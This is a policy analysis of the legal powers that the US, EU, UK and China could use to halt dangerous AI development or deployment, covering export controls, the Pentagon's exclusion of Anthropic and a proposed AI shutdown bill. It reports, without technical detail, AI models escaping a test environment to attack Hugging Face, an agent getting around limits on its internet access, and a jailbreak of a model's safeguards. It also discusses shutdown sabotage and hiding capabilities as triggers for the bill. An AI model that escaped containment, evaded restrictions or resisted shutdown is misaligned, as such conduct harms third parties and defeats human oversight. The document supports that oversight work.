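US officials who want to stop a dangerous AI project have no federal law written for that purpose, so they have to adapt laws passed to control trade, organise war production or protect government computers. EU officials have a law for taking a dangerous model off the market, but they could not enforce it before 2 August 2026. Britain would have to rely on general emergency powers. China has rules for public AI services and a great deal of informal control over its companies.

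### Export controls and emergency economic powers

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement within hours by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The law behind the regulations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge agencies for acting unreasonably. A developer could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but those cases are harder to win.

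The government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, but such controls can delay development only if a project depends on foreign engineers or foreign data centres.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might reach further, because it lets the president block transactions involving any property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury Department interprets "interest" very broadly, and several large AI developers have investors in the Gulf or Asia. If the president froze a developer's assets, American banks and cloud companies would have to stop dealing with it, so a developer that rents its chips could not keep training models for long.

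Courts might not let a president freeze an American company's assets. The Treasury has frozen the assets of US organisations before, including the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that it accused in 2001 of funding Hamas. But in 2009 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated the constitutional rights of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, by freezing its assets without a warrant. A frontier AI developer could afford a much longer legal fight than either charity.

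IEEPA also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's ban on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials. That argument would help it against an order to stop deploying the chatbot, but much less against one that barred it from paying for training chips. Presidents have used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, but not to stop an American developer's project.

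### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress meant the act to help the government get more of what it needed in wartime, not to stop companies from producing things, but a president could try to use it against a single AI project by assigning the project's chips to military work, leaving none for training. The act limits the president's control over the civilian market except for materials that are scarce and essential to defence, which might include AI chips. A court would also have to accept that stopping the project promotes national defence.

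The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers will also expire unless Congress renews them.

The president can also use the act to demand information. President Biden used this power in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests until President Trump revoked it. Officials could learn of a dangerous project from such reports, but they would need another power to stop it.

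The Defense Production Act came up again in February 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to use it to make the company drop restrictions on its Claude models. In this case, the government was trying to get more use out of an AI model rather than restrict it.

### What the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stopped

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This led to two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

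In measures announced in February and March 2026, the U.S. government told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It also banned all defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

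That last ban could have threatened Anthropic's ability to develop models. Amazon and Google, its main suppliers of computing power, both work for the Pentagon. If the government had enforced the ban literally, they would have had to choose between their defence contracts and one of their largest AI customers. If they had dropped Anthropic, it would have had to stop training for lack of chips, even though no official had ordered it to.

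Judge Rita Lin blocked most of these measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the statute behind the wider designation, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court made its order against the government permanent.

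Anthropic lost its other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The act lets an agency exclude a supplier if any person might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled by two votes to one that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority held that the government did not have to show a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

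Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop hostile or deceptive acts, such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Her reading fits the words around "manipulate" better. National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, almost any software company could count as a supply chain risk, because it can push updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks this one will probably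 succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The surviving designation covers much less than the original ban. It required the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and forbids contractors to use them in defence work. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military was still using Anthropic's models to support its operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The Pentagon did not say until September that it had stopped using them.

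Exclusion did not stop Anthropic from training models or selling them to other customers. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. On 19 November, Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq at a value of almost $2 trillion. On television the next day, a senior Pentagon official still called the company a supply chain risk.

The case is also a poor guide to how the government would treat a model it considered too dangerous, because the Pentagon objected to Claude's restrictions rather than its abilities. But it does show how courts may treat urgent action. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's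 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer fighting an emergency halt could face the same reasoning, and the halt might end before a court decided whether it was legal.

### Court orders

A federal judge can stop almost any activity, including a training run, but only if someone shows that it probably breaks a law. The judge also considers whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and how an order would affect each side and the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days if the other side has not had a chance to respond.

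Finding a law that the project breaks is difficult. No federal statute forbids training a dangerous model, and the state laws that cover frontier developers deal mostly with disclosure. An agency could sue over a different violation, as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has done with smaller companies. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app developer, required the company to delete users' pictures and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

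Private plaintiffs can ask for similar orders. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. Such an order would remove a finished model and could make a developer start again. But it would depend on how the developer obtained its data, not on how dangerous the model was, so a developer that had licensed all its data could build the same model legally.

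### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission would normally go through several stages before ordering a developer to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the EU market. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and other information from the developer. If these aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. For this it can demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API), or to the source code. Article 93 then lets it require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

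A developer that ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model brought in more than that in Europe, the developer might prefer to pay the fine rather than comply, at least until the Commission fined it again. It could also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, though the decision would normally stay in force during the case. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making the demand, and the Act sets no deadline for any of these steps. If a developer resisted, the Commission would probably need weeks or months to get its model off the market.

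*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The EU AI Act's exclusion for research and testing makes that doubtful for a model the developer has never sold in the EU. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

So far, the Commission has mainly requested information. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed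 summary of their training data.

In November, the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, it had not publicly ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

European data protection authorities have gone further, using a law that is not about AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had made changes that satisfied the authority. In January 2025, the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

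These authorities can also affect training. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok model, and X agreed to suspend that use. The suspension removed only one source of data, and Grok's development continued.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no law that lets officials stop the training or release of a frontier model because it is dangerous. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one in September 2026. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind deals involving AI companies, but only when someone acquires a company, a stake in one or its assets, so they have no grounds to intervene if a developer raises no money and sells nothing.

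In an extreme case, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security and existing laws would be too slow or ineffective. The regulations could ban specified activities and confiscate property, so they could stop development as well as deployment. Parliament would have to approve them within seven days, and they would lapse after 30 days unless ministers made new ones. Ministers have never used this power, not even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

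Emergency regulations would also apply only within the UK. Ministers could order staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters to stop work on a project, but could not switch off Google's data centres in the US, where colleagues might be able to continue the training run.

China's main AI rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. But the measures exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover a developer training a dangerous model for its own use.

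Chinese officials also have powers beyond these rules. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, four days after the company had listed its shares in New York against their wishes. Didi returned about a year and a half later. Officials can also bar executives from leaving the country, as they did with the founders of Manus, and companies have little chance of defeating them in court. China therefore probably has more capacity to halt a private project than its published AI rules suggest. The lack of independent review also makes mistakes and abuses harder to correct, and it does nothing to stop a dangerous project that the government wants.

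### The powers compared

| Power | Who uses it | What triggers it | What it can stop | Speed and review | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | BIS | A transfer to a foreign country or person | Foreign access; development only indirectly | Immediate; little court review | Chips, and two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| IEEPA | President | An emergency over a foreign threat | Payments and transfers; perhaps development | Immediate; courts can review it | Investment in Chinese AI companies |
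| Defense Production Act | President | A national defence need | Perhaps development, by reallocating chips | Untested as a way to halt a project | Reports on large training runs, until 2025 |
| Exclusion from US government contracts | Head of an agency | A supply chain risk | Use by the agency and its contractors | Immediate if urgent; court review afterwards | Anthropic, since March 2026 |
| US court order | Judge, at a plaintiff's request | A probable breach of a law | Development or deployment | A day or more; appeal | Deletion of models in settlements |
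| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | Deployment in the EU | Weeks or months; EU courts | Requests for information |
| EU data protection law | National authorities | Unlawful use of personal data | A service in one country; use of some training data | Days if urgent; national courts | ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy; Grok's training data |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | An emergency threatening serious damage | Development or deployment in the UK | Immediate; Parliament votes within seven days | None |
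| China's generative AI measures | Chinese regulators | A breach by a public service | Deployment in China | Fast; little independent review | Assessment and registration of services |

Governments have powers that could stop a training run, but they have never used them for that purpose. The powers they have used on AI mostly restrict customers, data or foreign access. Courts could stop development with the least legal improvisation, but a legislature would first have to make dangerous development illegal.

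### Representative Lieu's shutdown bill

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the federal government order an AI system to be slowed or shut down. Lieu mentioned the June order against Anthropic's models and, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner, complained that the Commerce Department had had to make awkward use of an export law.

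The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. The developer would carry out any order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not get its own switch or direct access to the developer's servers.

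The bill favours graded responses over an immediate shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider rules under which a developer could:

- slow a system down, or limit its users or computing power
- disable one of its capabilities
- suspend it or shut it down
- move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

If a model started deleting files at several power companies, the department might first order the developer to stop the model from running code, and suspend it only if that failed. Hospitals or banks that relied on the same model for harmless work would face less disruption from the first order than from a suspension.

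The department could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A system causes such an incident if it sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its capabilities or actions from monitoring. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage also counts, as does a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

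Some of these triggers are very broad. Models often do things their developers did not intend, and an official could describe a minor fault as the pursuit of an unintended goal. But every trigger requires something to have gone wrong already. The department could not use this power just because tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also could not use the power for an incident during testing, because the bill excludes "structured testing". The Hugging Face breach made the bill famous, but it began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would have covered it.

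The bill never mentions training. An order to stop a system from running could affect a developer's internal use of a model that it also sells, but not its use of a model that it keeps entirely to itself. Read literally, the revenue test also leaves out a model released this year, because the model earned nothing last year. The department could close this gap in its required annual update of the bill's definitions.

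Developers would have little chance to delay an order. They would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. They could then go to the D.C. Circuit, the court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A developer with $36.5 billion in yearly revenue, or $100 million a day, might be able to afford that. But the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, and a court ruling would be harder to ignore than the fine.

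Critics doubt that the government would use the power well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine Reason that officials were unlikely to be able to stop a cyberattack this way, and that companies might do only what the rules required instead of competing on safety. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) also describes concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to one incident, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Thierer's doubts about officials' speed are more serious, because officials would have only hours to learn about an incident, understand it and choose a measure that worked.

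The bill also conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic. It would require developers to be able to cut off their users, while the ruling suggests that this ability could itself make a supplier a risk to the Pentagon. Congress could resolve the conflict with an exception for shutdown controls that the law requires.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, but he would be in a stronger position because House Democrats, who will control the House from January, elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

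### What regulators know and who works for them

Even a well-designed shutdown law would fail if officials learned about a dangerous project too late. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. A government that relied on the developer's reports could not have known sooner.

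Under Lieu's bill, a developer would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That is enough time for an investigation but far too long to stop an attack in progress. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets shorter deadlines for the worst cases. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta.

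Reports describe what has already happened, so to find out what a model could do, officials need to test it or hire people who can. In the US, that is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. More staff would help CAISI test more models, but would not give it the authority to inspect one that a developer refused to share.

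The FRONTIER Act, whose limits on state laws caused much dispute, would give federal officials more information. It would require developers of frontier models to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A revised version would also require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. These disclosures and audits could reveal dangerous internal projects that a law about public releases would miss. Congress had passed neither version by the beginning of December.

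The EU has the opposite problem, since the Commission has the authority to inspect models but few people to do it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request about its training data the following month. The AI Office can also draw on 60 independent experts and a confidential tool for whistleblowers to report violations (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). These help it decide where to look, but a thorough evaluation of one frontier model could still require much of the unit's staff.

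Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested many frontier models before their release, but only because developers let it. If the institute found a model too dangerous to release, it could warn the developer and ministers, but the gaps in British law described above would limit ministers' power to stop the release.

Lieu's bill would give the shutdown power to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks. CISA knows how to respond to cyberattacks, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and has little experience evaluating frontier models. It would need help from CAISI or outside experts to judge whether a developer had shut a model down, particularly if copies were running in several data centres.

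### Voluntary pauses and the White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, developers stopped some of their own work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI said it was pausing training and some other uses of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

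These pauses affected development directly, which most legal powers cannot do. They show that a frontier developer can interrupt training without destroying its business, so it could comply with a government order for a short halt. But the companies decided what to stop, for how long and when it was safe to continue. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. No official had to approve these decisions, and outsiders had no reliable way to check that the work had stopped.

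The developers also had good reasons of their own to pause. Their agents had attacked other companies' systems, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or much stricter laws. A government needs the power to halt projects mainly for cases where the developer thinks the danger is small or the reward is too large to give up, and a voluntary pause provides no evidence about what would happen in those cases.

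On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to introduce internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The government could criticise a company that broke its promises, but the accord would give officials no legal ground to stop the company's work.

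The accord could still help governments learn about dangerous projects, if the auditors find them and tell officials in time. But the company would pay the auditor, and other companies could decline to sign. The president's commitment to halting projects is also doubtful. On the day of the signing, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. His administration was willing to restrict Anthropic's models in June, so it may be ready to act against a specific threat while opposing general rules.

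Some members of Congress want to go further. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate serious AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Moran, who co-sponsored Lieu's bill, co-chairs the caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Most existing powers also concern deployment.

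The European Commission's willingness to act may depend on how much it fears American retaliation. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Withdrawing a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a fine, and would also deprive European businesses of the model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, wants the Commission to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. She expects its first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years", and those months end in early February 2027.

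## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The US government has once forced a frontier developer to take its newest models off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by midnight nobody could use either model. The department relied on a law written for goods and information that cross borders, and no court ever decided whether that law covers using an AI model over the internet.

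### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with more safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling part of a cyberattack. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

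Researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had a series of tense calls.

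The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company now needed a licence to give the models to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's engineers in California. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers.

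Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, although the letter had not demanded a worldwide shutdown. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. If Anthropic had already known which users were American, it could have kept serving them, and the order would have only partly halted the two models' use.

### Two accounts of the flaw

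The day after the shutdown, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's version. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and the government had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, so the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks thought the flaw was serious enough to give users a working cyber weapon. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

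Anthropic described the flaw as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. The company said it had seen only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government held every developer to the same standard. It also said that probably no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

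Anthropic later tested this claim on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

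The administration and Anthropic both accept that Amazon found a real bypass and that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 before the order. They disagree about how dangerous the bypass was, and Anthropic has the better evidence on that point because the government never published its own. There is less evidence about Amodei's conduct. Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to act comes only from the administration's side, and Anthropic's timeline includes no such refusal.

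The government may also have been worried about China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the order to fears that Chinese users had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials had not raised this in talks about Fable 5. Chinese access would fit the letter's legal grounds better than the jailbreak does, since Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence.

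Some observers suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, which suggests officials' concern about hacking was at least partly sincere.

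### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained off the market.

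On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) lists the three promises that Lutnick said Anthropic had made:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, for future models as well as these two
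- to tell the government about any malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for bringing it back and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal. The second promise could matter most for later models because it gives officials a say before release, even without a new law.

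Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness was the reason for the order.

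### The legal grounds

Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS had used such letters before, for instance to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. These letters usually concern particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

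Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS require a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach those services.

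That purpose doesn't explain why a British hospital should need a licence. The government could reply that if the order covered only a few countries, people there could evade it by disguising their location with a virtual private network (VPN). But the order didn't restrict Americans, who can also pass on a model's answers, as the think tank R Street points out.

The other ground is a statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. According to a letter from four House members, the same section requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies such a technology. The government gave no public notice before the June order.

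The government also relied on the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), which applies to releases of "technology" or source code, to cover foreigners inside the US. This meant a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence, just as a user in Toronto did.

### Whether using a model is an export

Few lawyers doubt that the government can control the transfer of a model's weights abroad, but Fable 5's users received only its answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote about the order three days after it arrived, distinguishes three things the order might have controlled.

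| What the order might control | Who would lose access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them | Few, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreigners who ask for them | The letter restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS had long said that using software remotely is not an export |

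BIS took that last position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. According to a 2016 rule, a person does not receive technology by "merely seeing an item briefly" or by having potential access to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating a chatbot's reply as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that most members thought BIS lacked it.

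The government's best argument is probably the risk of distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, selling answers abroad amounts to slowly exporting the model.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers this argument by comparing the models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export. Distillation is arguably much easier now than reconstructing source code, but it still takes a very large number of questions. The distillation argument would therefore justify limits on customers who ask millions of questions, but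 hardly a ban on a foreigner who asks one.

Rozenshtein finds the argument about dangerous answers more plausible. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore count as technology, and the user would certainly have received it. Under this argument, a ban on all foreign use would be lawful only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers, so the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

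Anthropic also had a possible defence in 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, which exempts software that is already widely available, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 before the order. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the argument about remote use, since a company that has never handed over its model has not distributed it widely.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He added that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. These statements do not explain why answering a prompt is an export.

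BIS was more cautious in November. Its rule on foreign data centres controls shipments of chips and changes in how data centres use them. Declaring that renting out computing power is an export would have been simpler, and BIS could have done that if it had been sure of the theory behind the June order.

The order had a firm basis for keeping foreign staff away from the weights but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users, the people it mainly affected. BIS could have chosen a more careful method. Mayer Brown suggests it could publish a temporary control on all models above certain technical limits, so that every developer would know which abilities worry the government.

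### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions to answer by 26 June. They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested rival models by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the flaw first (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). One of the signatories, Ted Lieu, introduced his shutdown bill a month later.

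In his testimony, Kessler only partly answered the question about consultation between agencies. He explained the usual procedure for "is informed" letters, but the representatives had asked about the separate procedure in the statute on emerging technologies. In August, five senators again asked the administration to explain its legal authority and how a company could appeal. In their letter (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), they called for a law that would set clear standards but still let the government act quickly.

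The only known legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had been building Fable 5 into its products, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. The company asked the court to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

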